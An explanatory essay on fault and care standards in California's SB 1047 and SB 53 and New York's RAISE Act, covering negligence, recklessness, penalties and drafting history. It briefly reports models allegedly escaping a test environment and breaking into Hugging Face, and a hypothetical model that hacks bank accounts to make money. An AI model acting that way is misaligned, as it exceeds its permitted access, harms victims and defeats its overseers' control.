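# Standards of fault and care in California's and New York's frontier AI bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

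## The legal ideas behind the bills: fault, care and penalties

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California and New York passed four texts on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train. They are California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and two versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The legislators were concerned with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with nobody supervising it. The four texts differ on what a developer must do wrong before the state can punish it. Lawyers have long-established terms for these differences, most of which can be explained with the example of a car with bad brakes.

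### Degrees of fault

If a driver's brakes fail on a hill and the car hits a pedestrian, his degree of fault depends on what he did about the brakes beforehand and on his state of mind.

Negligence, the mildest kind of fault, means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A driver who hears his brakes grind for a month and does nothing is negligent, even if the danger never occurred to him, because a reasonable driver would have had them checked. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, gives three main factors for judging care, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its possible severity, and the burden of precautions. Judge Learned Hand expressed much the same idea as a formula in 1947. Under his formula, a person is negligent if he skips a precaution whose burden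 (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If a $60 inspection would have removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million accident, skipping it was negligent because the expected loss was $1,000. Courts seldom have such exact numbers, and the problem is worse with frontier AI because L may be enormous and informed people disagree widely about P.

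Gross negligence is a much larger departure from reasonable care than ordinary negligence. An example is driving for fifteen years without ever having the brakes serviced. Courts in different states word the distinction differently.

The clearest definitions of the more serious categories come from criminal law, in the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), the culpability rules of twenty-five states show its influence. The four AI texts are civil, so the Code does not govern them, but most American lawyers have roughly its meanings in mind when they read a word like "knowingly".

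Under the Code a person acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A mechanic tells the driver on Monday that the brakes could go at any moment, and on Tuesday he drives down the hill anyway. A person acts negligently, in the Code's sense, when he should have been aware of such a risk and was not. The brakes may be equally bad in both cases, and the hill equally steep. What makes the driver reckless is that he took in the warning and went ahead. (The Code also requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct for negligence as well as for recklessness, so its negligence sits closer to what civil lawyers call gross negligence.)

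Knowledge is a more serious state of mind. A driver who knows that his brakes don't work, and lets the car roll towards a packed crossing, is practically certain that he will hit someone. He causes the injury knowingly, even if he would rather the crossing were empty. He acts with intent, which the Code calls purpose, if he is trying to hit someone. Proof of a more serious state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a less serious one, so a driver cannot escape a charge of negligence by showing that he acted deliberately. Refusing to look does not always protect him either. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. A driver who strongly suspects that his brake line is cut and avoids looking under the car therefore counts as knowing that it is cut.

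Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness or of any state of mind. Under strict liability for brake failure, the driver would be liable even if he had collected the car from the garage that morning and the new part had an invisible flaw. The Code mostly confines strict liability to minor offences and to statutes in which the legislature plainly meant to impose it. Where a criminal statute is silent on state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness by default. That default does not apply to civil statutes, and a court may read silence in them as requiring no fault. A developer could therefore be strictly liable under a civil AI statute that says only that it "shall" publish or report something.

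### Four places to put fault

The Code attaches a state of mind to each element of an offence separately, so a crime can require knowledge of one fact and only negligence about another. The drafters of a civil statute can do the same in four places.

| Where fault sits | A brake law of this kind | What the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The duty | Drivers must take reasonable care to keep their brakes working. | The driver's upkeep fell short. Nobody need have crashed. |
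| A ban on an outcome | Nobody may drive a car whose brakes create an unreasonable risk. | The risk was unreasonable, whatever upkeep the driver had done. |
| The definition of the harm | An owner answers for a "serious road harm", meaning a death that reckless driving causes. | The person at the wheel was reckless, even if the owner was at home. |
| The remedy | The state may fine a driver only if he knew of the defect. | The driver knew, in addition to having broken the rule. |

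A ban on unreasonable risk is the hardest of these to classify, because the phrase leaves unclear whether a court should measure the risk as it really was or as a reasonable person would have seen it at the time. Under the first reading, the driver with the invisible flaw in a new part has violated the ban, and the rule is close to strict liability. Under the second, he has not, and the ban adds little to a duty of care. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to California's first bill, explains an unreasonable risk, almost circularly, as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable.

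A fault requirement in the definition of the harm is easy to miss because it can apply to someone or something other than the defendant. In the brake law it applies to the person who borrowed the car, and in the AI bills it can apply to the model, for example when a bill counts damage only if the model did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

Two state laws from autumn 2026 use fault differently. Pennsylvania's law on deceptive AI advertising, which Sidley's *AI Monitor Developments* (2026) summarises, makes fault part of the violation. It forbids advertisers to spread certain misleading material "knowingly, recklessly, or willfully", so an honest mistake does not break the law. California's Assembly Bill 2 makes fault and actual harm conditions of a penalty. According to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026), a social media company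 that has negligently harmed children faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per child.

A law can therefore be strict in its duties and lenient in its penalties. Suppose a law requires every driver to carry an inspection certificate and accepts no excuse for failing to, but lets the state fine only drivers whose brakes have killed someone. The duty is strict, but a driver with no certificate who has hit nobody has little to fear. A legislature can also back a forgiving duty, such as "take reasonable care", with a ruinous penalty.

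### Remedies, and who may ask for them

A pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes can seek compensatory damages, which cover losses such as her hospital bill and lost wages. To get them, she must prove more than the bad brakes. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Quiroz v. ALCOA Inc* sets out the usual elements of a negligence claim: a duty to meet some standard of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link between the breach and the injury, and actual damage. People can also bring such claims against AI developers. Punitive damages are an extra sum meant to punish and deter. Courts generally reserve them for conduct well beyond ordinary carelessness, such as a driver laughing at his mechanic's warning about the brakes.

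A civil penalty is paid to the state for breaking a statute. No one needs to have suffered a loss unless the statute requires it. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In the car example, it would keep the car off the road until the brakes work. Remedies that can apply before an accident are attractive for the harms these bills address, because damages come only afterwards and depend on the defendant having enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

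A plaintiff can ask for nearly all of this in one complaint. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit of 1 June 2026 pleads both negligence and strict liability, and seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction, damages and disgorgement (the surrender of profits). In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General also accuses Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of "reckless and willful" conduct. Lawyers routinely plead several degrees of fault at once so that the case survives if the evidence supports only the mildest.

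A statute's effect depends on who may sue as well as on what they may ask for. Some statutes create a private right of action, which lets injured people sue over a violation. Others let only a public official sue, normally the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer. An attorney general has limited staff and political priorities, and can decline a case or settle it quietly. Private plaintiffs bring more suits, including weak ones, and a company cannot negotiate with all of them in advance. The four AI texts leave penalties mainly to the attorney general. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

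An attorney general can also use older law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July in which its models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The suit relies on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The allegations are untested. Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". The word "knowingly" applies to the conditions of the test. Calling the break-in "foreseeable" is, on its own, the language of negligence, because it means OpenAI should have seen the break-in coming, whether or not anyone there did.

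Three developers might release the same dangerous model for different reasons. The first tested it thoroughly with the best methods available, but the tests missed the danger. The second ran a few cursory tests and missed a problem that a competent team would have found. The third found the problem, discussed it and released the model anyway because a rival was about to launch. The harm to victims is the same in each case. Under strict liability, all three companies are liable. Under a negligence rule, the thorough tester is not. Under a recklessness rule, the careless tester isn't liable either, which gives developers a reason not to look very hard, since a company that has found nothing has usually not consciously disregarded anything. Higher levels of fault are also harder to prove, because expert witnesses can testify to what a reasonable laboratory would have tested, but the state needs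 a company's internal messages to show what it knew.

### Which models, and how the texts became law

All four texts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months to reach it. SB 1047 also required the compute to be worth at least $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the *Section-By-Section Summary*. In the final RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets out, the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

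Compute measures size and only indirectly danger, as a lorry's weight does. It is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. Crossing the threshold makes the developer subject to the law, but it is not an offence and does not imply fault.

New York has two RAISE Acts because of a local custom called the chapter amendment, in which the legislature agrees to change a bill later in exchange for the governor's signature now. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) gives a hypothetical case. The legislature votes to cut a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but wants to avoid the publicity of a veto, so she signs it on a promise that the legislature will raise the limit to $12,000 in the next session. The talks are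 closed to the public, and the first bill is the law until the second becomes law. The promise is not legally binding, but according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), no legislature has tried breaking one, and Governor Kathy Hochul has used chapter amendments to change roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her. John Kaehny, Reinvent Albany's director, complained to New York Focus in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) that the practice makes the state government less accountable.

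In a signing memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the first RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which by a plain count was 19 March 2026. The agreed replacement, whose closing sections the New York State Senate also prints, moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign the replacement until 27 March 2026. The first RAISE Act therefore seems to have been in force, on paper, for eight days.

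The four texts, in the order in which the legislatures first passed them:

- SB 1047, California. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, describes the law he signed afterwards as narrower.
- First RAISE Act, New York (S6953-B/A6453-B). The legislature passed it in June 2025. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition of a chapter amendment that replaced it.
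- SB 53, California. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, before New York's bill had reached signature, as Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported. It took effect on 1 January 2026.
- Final RAISE Act, New York (S8828/A9449). By the chronology of Pozza, Scott and White (2026), legislators introduced it on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It takes effect on 1 January 2027; the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

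## What SB 1047 required and how it would have punished breaches

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), combined a duty of care with a flat ban. A developer had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also could not use or release a model that posed such a risk, and the ban mentioned neither care nor knowledge. Both rules applied to the company that first trained the model, or to one that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an existing model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the $100 million cost threshold. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, explained in September 2024 that the cost threshold was meant to keep small companies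 outside the bill's scope.

### What counted as critical harm

A covered model, or a derivative of one, had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Four kinds of harm qualified:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
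- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The California Legislature gave no number for "mass" casualties. By including the words "materially enable", SB 1047 required developers to guard against enabling an attack as well as causing one. This matters because many of the worst scenarios involve a human attacker, and ordinary negligence law is unsettled on when a defendant is liable for someone else's misuse. Courts tend not to hold a defendant liable if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, and some have shielded gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024).

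The category for autonomous conduct is strange because it uses human mental states to classify what a model does. The conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and it must be something that would be a crime if a human did it. That crime must be either one in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding such a crime.

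Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case that fits the category. A user tells a model to make money, and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. A person who emptied other people's accounts would be guilty of theft, a crime of intent, so the conduct qualifies, and it becomes a critical harm once the losses reach $500 million. If a model running part of the electricity grid with little supervision instead misjudged demand and caused a $600 million blackout, the blackout would fall outside the category. A human engineer who made the same mistake would be careless at worst, and ordinary carelessness is not one of the listed mental states. The attorney general could still call the blackout a grave harm of comparable severity, but if courts routinely accepted that argument, the mental-state test would exclude very little.

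Probably no one has to decide whether a model can intend things. Because the bill has the words "if committed by a human", a court would most naturally imagine a person doing the same things in the same circumstances and infer that person's state of mind as a jury would. A developer might reply that a crime of intent requires intent, and that the state must find it in the model itself. Nothing in the bill clearly rules out that reply, which would turn the trial into a dispute between experts over the model's logs.

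Under SB 1047, a model's criminal-looking conduct helps to show only that a critical harm occurred, not that the developer was at fault, since the developer may have tested the model very well. The bill had no rule letting such conduct stand in for evidence of fault, but Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes one for ordinary negligence cases. When a model behaves much as a criminal would, the victim's case would reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

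The definition had three exclusions. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. It also did not count if someone had combined the model with other software and the model contributed nothing material, or if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model neither caused nor materially enabled the harm. For the third exclusion, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would look for a "but-for" cause by considering whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's help.

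The exclusion for public information is harder to apply. The LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* objects that the "ordinary person" of tort law knows little more than that ice makes roads slippery, so basic facts about computers might fall outside the exclusion. That seems too pessimistic, since the test was what such a person could find, not what they already knew. But a virology paper in a public library is a difficult case. An ordinary person can obtain it but can't understand it, and a chatbot is dangerous partly because it explains things.

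### Reasonable care before training and before release

Section 22603 imposed duties at two stages. Before training began, the developer had to have cybersecurity suited to the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-resourced hackers, and a way to shut the model down promptly. It also had to have a written safety and security protocol. Under section 22603(a)(3)(A), the protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

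No sentence of the bill creates that duty, and the protocol rule refers to it as if it already existed. In a sense it did, because section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care or skill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described this rule as existing law when the committee considered the March draft. The bill comes closest to stating the duty separately in section 22603(a)(8), which required reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

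The other set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. So a company would have needed to meet them before using an unreleased model to write its own commercial software. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Section 22603(b)(3) required reasonable care to implement safeguards against critical harm. Section 22603(b)(4) required reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions and any resulting critical harm back to it.

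SB 1047 went further than existing negligence law, though the *Section-By-Section Summary* describes its requirements as adding clarity to that law. In an ordinary negligence lawsuit, a developer is liable for carelessness only after somebody gets hurt. Under SB 1047, a developer would have broken the law as soon as it started training a model, or released one, without taking the care required at that stage.

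Several other duties had no care qualifier. The developer had to ensure that its staff followed the protocol as written, publish a redacted copy, review the protocol every year, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These incidents included the theft or escape of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's behaviour), a critical failure of controls, and a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, each only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The 72 hours ran from when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had happened, so it could not delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion.

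The strict duty to follow the protocol would have given a cautious lawyer a reason to keep it vague. But the bill also required the protocol to state its requirements specifically enough for a third party to check whether the developer had met them, and a poor protocol would have counted against the developer when a court judged the developer's care.

Most of the duties also covered derivatives, but the definition included a fine-tuned copy of a model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a $500 fine-tune that removed the safeguards. The *Summary* treats any modified version as a derivative, which is probably what the legislators meant. The gap mattered less than it might have, because the protocol had to describe how the developer's tests dealt with later modifications, and the bill counted the removal of safeguards as a modification, so developers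 still had to account for it in testing.

### The ban on use and release

Under section 22603(c), a developer could not release a covered model or derivative, or use it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

To enforce the care duties, the attorney general would have had to prove that the developer's conduct fell short, but the ban required proof only that the risk was unreasonable. Whether diligence was a defence would have depended on how the court measured the risk. New York's first RAISE Act used the same phrase and raised the same question. SB 1047 ended with an instruction to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and the state would have cited that to argue that the court should measure the actual risk.

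The ban did not cover training. A developer could train a model that turned out to be dangerous and keep studying it, as long as the developer had taken reasonable care and did not allow other uses of the model.

Suppose a model looks safe at launch, but six months later researchers find that it can design a pathogen. If the developer sells access through its own servers, it can withdraw the model, and would arguably breach the ban by continuing to offer it. If it has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot control the copies people have already downloaded. The bill's shutdown requirement would not have applied to those copies, because it covered only copies the developer controlled. Whether the developer breached the ban by publishing the weights in the first place would again depend on how a court measured the risk.

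### How a court would have judged care

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" to whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
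- the quality and rigour with which it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

SB 1047's care factors all concerned the people who build the model. They therefore avoided a problem that Choi identifies in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), that most approaches to AI safety focus on the technology and draw attention away from the workers who design, test and maintain it.

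Comparing a developer with its rivals resembles how courts already use industry custom. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers to set the custom, all under the same pressure to launch. If they all skipped an expensive test, skipping it would look normal, but if one adopted it, the others would look inferior. The comparison could therefore have lowered the standard or raised it. Because it was not conclusive, a court could still have found the whole field careless, or accepted that a company had a good reason for an unusual protocol. The duty to publish redacted protocols would have made the comparison practicable, at least for the unredacted parts.

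The factor on investigation addressed a known weakness of liability. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, because a company that finds a danger creates evidence against itself. Under SB 1047, failing to investigate would also have been evidence of carelessness, and a developer that skipped the assessment before release would already have broken the law. Some temptation to avoid finding risks would have remained, because a developer could still have chosen tests that were unlikely to find much. The state would then have needed an expert witness to explain to a court why a competent laboratory would have chosen different tests.

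The bill's four listed factors included neither the cost of precautions (the B in Learned Hand's formula) nor the benefits of the model. The list was not exhaustive, so a developer could still have argued that a safeguard cost too much. But it would have had to base that argument on general negligence law, while the state's lawyers could have relied on the listed factors.

Under section 22603(i), the developer also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The developer could reject this advice after considering it, but one that rejected a standard recommendation without recording its reasons would have looked worse under the factor on documentation. By 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to add its own guidance, which the *Summary* describes as voluntary.

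The factors apply to "reasonable care", but the ban on release does not use that phrase. Even a developer with the best protocol in the industry therefore could not be sure that the protocol would count in its favour if the state sued under the ban.

### Civil penalties

Only the attorney general could sue for civil penalties. He could recover a penalty from a developer that broke its safety duties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation.

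| Cost of training compute | First violation, at most | Each later violation, at most | As a share of a $500 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | 2%, then 6% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | 20%, then 60% |

These percentages applied to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. Salaries, data costs and the company's revenue did not count, so even a very rich company faced a low maximum penalty if its model was cheap to train.

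The harm needed for a penalty was much smaller than a critical harm. Critical harm mattered earlier, in deciding whether the developer had broken its duty. Suppose a developer neglects its safeguards against major cyberattacks, and a criminal uses the model to steal $2 million from a hospital. The theft is far below the $500 million threshold for critical harm, but the developer may have failed to take reasonable care against the larger attack, and the same failure may have led to the theft. If the model cost $1 billion to train, the penalty could reach $100 million.

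The developer in that case could have argued that the thief caused the loss. The penalty clause applies to a violation that "causes" harm, and omits the phrase "or materially enables" that appears throughout the rest of the bill. The state could have answered that an event can have more than one legal cause, or that the violation was in any case an imminent threat to public safety. It is hard to guess which side a court would have taken.

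SB 1047 set no civil penalty for a purely clerical breach, even if it was deliberate. A company's refusal to publish its safety and security protocol, for example, would seldom injure anyone by itself. The attorney general could still seek a court order and legal costs.

The California Legislature also did not explain how to count violations. One reckless release might breach the duty to follow the protocol, the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards, and the ban on release. If those counted as three violations, the maximum penalty would be 70% of the compute cost (10% for the first and 30% for each of the others), which is $70 million on a $100 million model and $700 million on a $1 billion one. The developer would argue that a single release was one violation, with a maximum penalty of 10%.

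Even so, the penalties are small compared with the harms. If the developer of a $100 million model could spend $20 million on further tests that would remove a 1-in-10 chance of a $500 million loss, then by Hand's formula it should run them, because the expected loss is $50 million. But the expected penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. A company that considered only the penalty would skip the tests, so most of the deterrent had to come from damages.

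### Damages and injunctions

The final bill let the attorney general recover monetary damages but did not specify who would receive them, although it directed penalties to a state enforcement fund. In the March draft, the damages were for "persons aggrieved", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the final text omits those words. The damages were probably still meant to compensate victims, since the *Summary* describes them as redress for harm. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but they kept their ordinary negligence claims because it left other laws and remedies in place.

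An essay in Lawfare on an earlier draft called the bill's rules and penalties reasonable and argued for adding strict liability. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes, even when it was careful, still profits from a model that does more good than harm, but has no reason to build one that does more harm than good. Under SB 1047, a careful developer would have owed nothing if it had obeyed the ban and met its strict duties. Under either approach, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, damages cannot make a company take proper precautions against a loss greater than everything it owns. A company worth $50 billion would lose no more from a $1 trillion catastrophe than from a $100 billion one.

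The bill relied on California's general rule for punitive damages, section 3294(a) of the Civil Code, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. Malice means intending to injure someone, or despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. Oppression is despicable conduct that subjects a person to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights. Fraud means intentionally misrepresenting or concealing an important fact to deprive someone of property or legal rights or otherwise injure them.

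Malice by conscious disregard is the most likely of these grounds for punitive damages in an AI case. It is close to recklessness, but the conduct must also be despicable, meaning that reasonable people would find it contemptible. A developer would not owe punitive damages for merely careless testing, but it might well owe them if its executives released a model after the safety team had reported that it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

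The state would have had to prove the oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that it was highly probable. In most civil cases, a plaintiff need only show that a fact is more likely true than not. Courts do not put percentages on these standards, but a jury that was about 60% sure of the executives' state of mind could not have awarded punitive damages. Section 3294(b), which SB 1047 did not cite, also limits when a corporation pays punitive damages for an employee's misconduct. An officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or ratified the misconduct, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety.

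A court could have issued an injunction without any harm or imminent threat, ordering a developer to publish its protocol, hire an auditor or hold back a release. This would have been useful only if the attorney general learned of the breach in time. The attorney general could have demanded the unredacted protocol and audit report. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for going to the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was out of compliance. It would have protected them too if they reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law.

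Under SB 1047, a developer would not have needed anyone's permission to release a new model, and its first compliance statement would have been due up to 30 days after release. Unless an employee came forward or the published protocol was plainly inadequate, the state might well have learned of a problem only after the model was in use.

### Auditors and signing officers

From 1 January 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire an outside auditor each year to assess its steps to comply and its internal controls, and to identify any failures. An auditor who broke these rules would have faced a penalty only if he did so "intentionally or with reckless disregard". He would have owed nothing for carelessly failing to notice that the developer had never run half of its tests, but would have faced a penalty if he suspected this and decided not to check. SB 1047 thus held the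 developer to reasonable care and the auditor to a much easier standard. The *Summary* mentions penalties only for auditors who "knowingly" broke the rules or lied, but the final text also covered recklessness.

The auditor penalty is poorly drafted. Section 22606(a)(3) singles out paragraph (6) of the audit rules, which requires the developer to publish the audit report, and specifies no state of mind for a breach of it. The drafters surely meant paragraph (7), which prohibits knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report. An auditor who lied would still have been liable, because a knowing lie is an intentional violation.

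The bill is also unclear about the size of the fines. As written, the $50,000 limit for a first violation covered only operators of large computing clusters, who had to check the identity of customers buying enough compute to train a covered model. A court would probably have applied it to auditors too. Later violations could bring fines of up to $100,000 each, with a limit of $10 million in total for related violations. None of these fines would do much to deter a large audit firm.

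The developer also had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. It also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance and which materials the officer had reviewed.

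The *Summary* notes that the bill had no criminal penalties by the time it passed, so signing created no criminal liability under it, but the signature could be used as evidence. An executive who has signed a document describing the risk that a model will help to make nerve agents cannot easily testify that nobody senior had considered that risk. The signature would therefore help the state to prove conscious disregard and, because the executive is an officer, to overcome the protection for corporations in section 3294(b). A developer that had honestly described the remaining risk and explained why its safeguards were adequate could also have used the statement in its defence, as a dated record of its care.

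### Contracts and subsidiaries

A developer facing liabilities of this size might try to pass them on to its customers, for example through terms of service that required any business using the model to reimburse it for penalties and damages. Section 22606(c)(1) would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for violating the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products or services. It would also have voided terms that waived that liability or made it harder to enforce. Insurance seems to have been allowed, because an insurer takes on the risk for a premium and gets no access to the model in return. General contract law would have determined whether terms dealing with ordinary negligence claims, as opposed to violations of SB 1047, were enforceable.

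A corporate group might also try to limit what the state could collect by training its models in a subsidiary that owned little beyond a contract for rented chips, since a parent company does not normally answer for its subsidiary's debts. Section 22606(c)(2) required a court to disregard the separation between affiliated companies, as far as the law allowed, if it found that they had taken steps in setting up their structure to limit or avoid liability "purposely and unreasonably", and that the structure would as a result frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction. The affiliates would then be jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

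The word "purposely" set a strict standard. A corporate group that had created its subsidiary for tax reasons, and noticed only after an accident that the arrangement also protected the parent, would have had a good defence. Where the rule applied, the state could have reached the assets of the whole group, but the damages from a large enough catastrophe would have exceeded those assets.

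## Why SB 1047 was opposed, amended and vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times before sending it to Newsom, according to the California Legislature's records, and added the duty of reasonable care only in August. Earlier drafts were stricter. They first required a developer to exclude the possibility that its model was dangerous, and later to give "reasonable assurance" that it was not.

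### How the standard changed

| Draft | What the developer had to show | What it had to certify under penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | It could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or else it trained under safeguards | The safety determination |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability, or else it trained under safeguards | The exemption and yearly compliance |
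| 18 June (committee proposal) | A protocol giving reasonable assurance that it would produce no model with an unreasonable risk | Compliance, at release and yearly |
| August | Reasonable care | Nothing |

The draft of 8 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had the strictest wording. Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A capability was hazardous if someone could use it to cause harm, such as mass casualties with a biological weapon, in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. It counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had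 fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

Developers cannot test a model before building it, so the draft let them compare it with another model instead. A model qualified if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and be no more capable in general, than a model that "manifestly lacks" hazardous capabilities or one that had already qualified. This comparison was of little use to a company building the most capable model so far.

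The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the requirement a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to test the model to make the determination but could not train the model until it had made one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the draft required a developer only to decide whether it could make the determination. The committee thought most developers probably could not, but they could still train the model with cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a written protocol in place, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee was right about the text, because the determination exempted developers from the main duties, and a company does not break the law by failing to qualify for an exemption.

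The early drafts also protected a developer that wrongly made the determination in good faith, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. The developer lost that protection if it had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk. According to the Senate committee's summary, a risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it by the time of release. The summary contained no requirement that the other developer had told anyone. Read literally, the rule could have blamed a company for missing a danger that a rival had found and kept secret. That is harsher than negligence, because a reasonable person cannot act on information they have no way of knowing.

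The Chamber of Commerce coalition also objected to "potential criminal liability". Liability for perjury would have fallen on individuals. In California, perjury means wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so an honest but mistaken certificate would not normally qualify. But section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who certified without qualification that a model had no hazardous capability, when the tests could not show that, would have had reason to worry. The officer could have avoided this risk by stating any doubts in the certificate.

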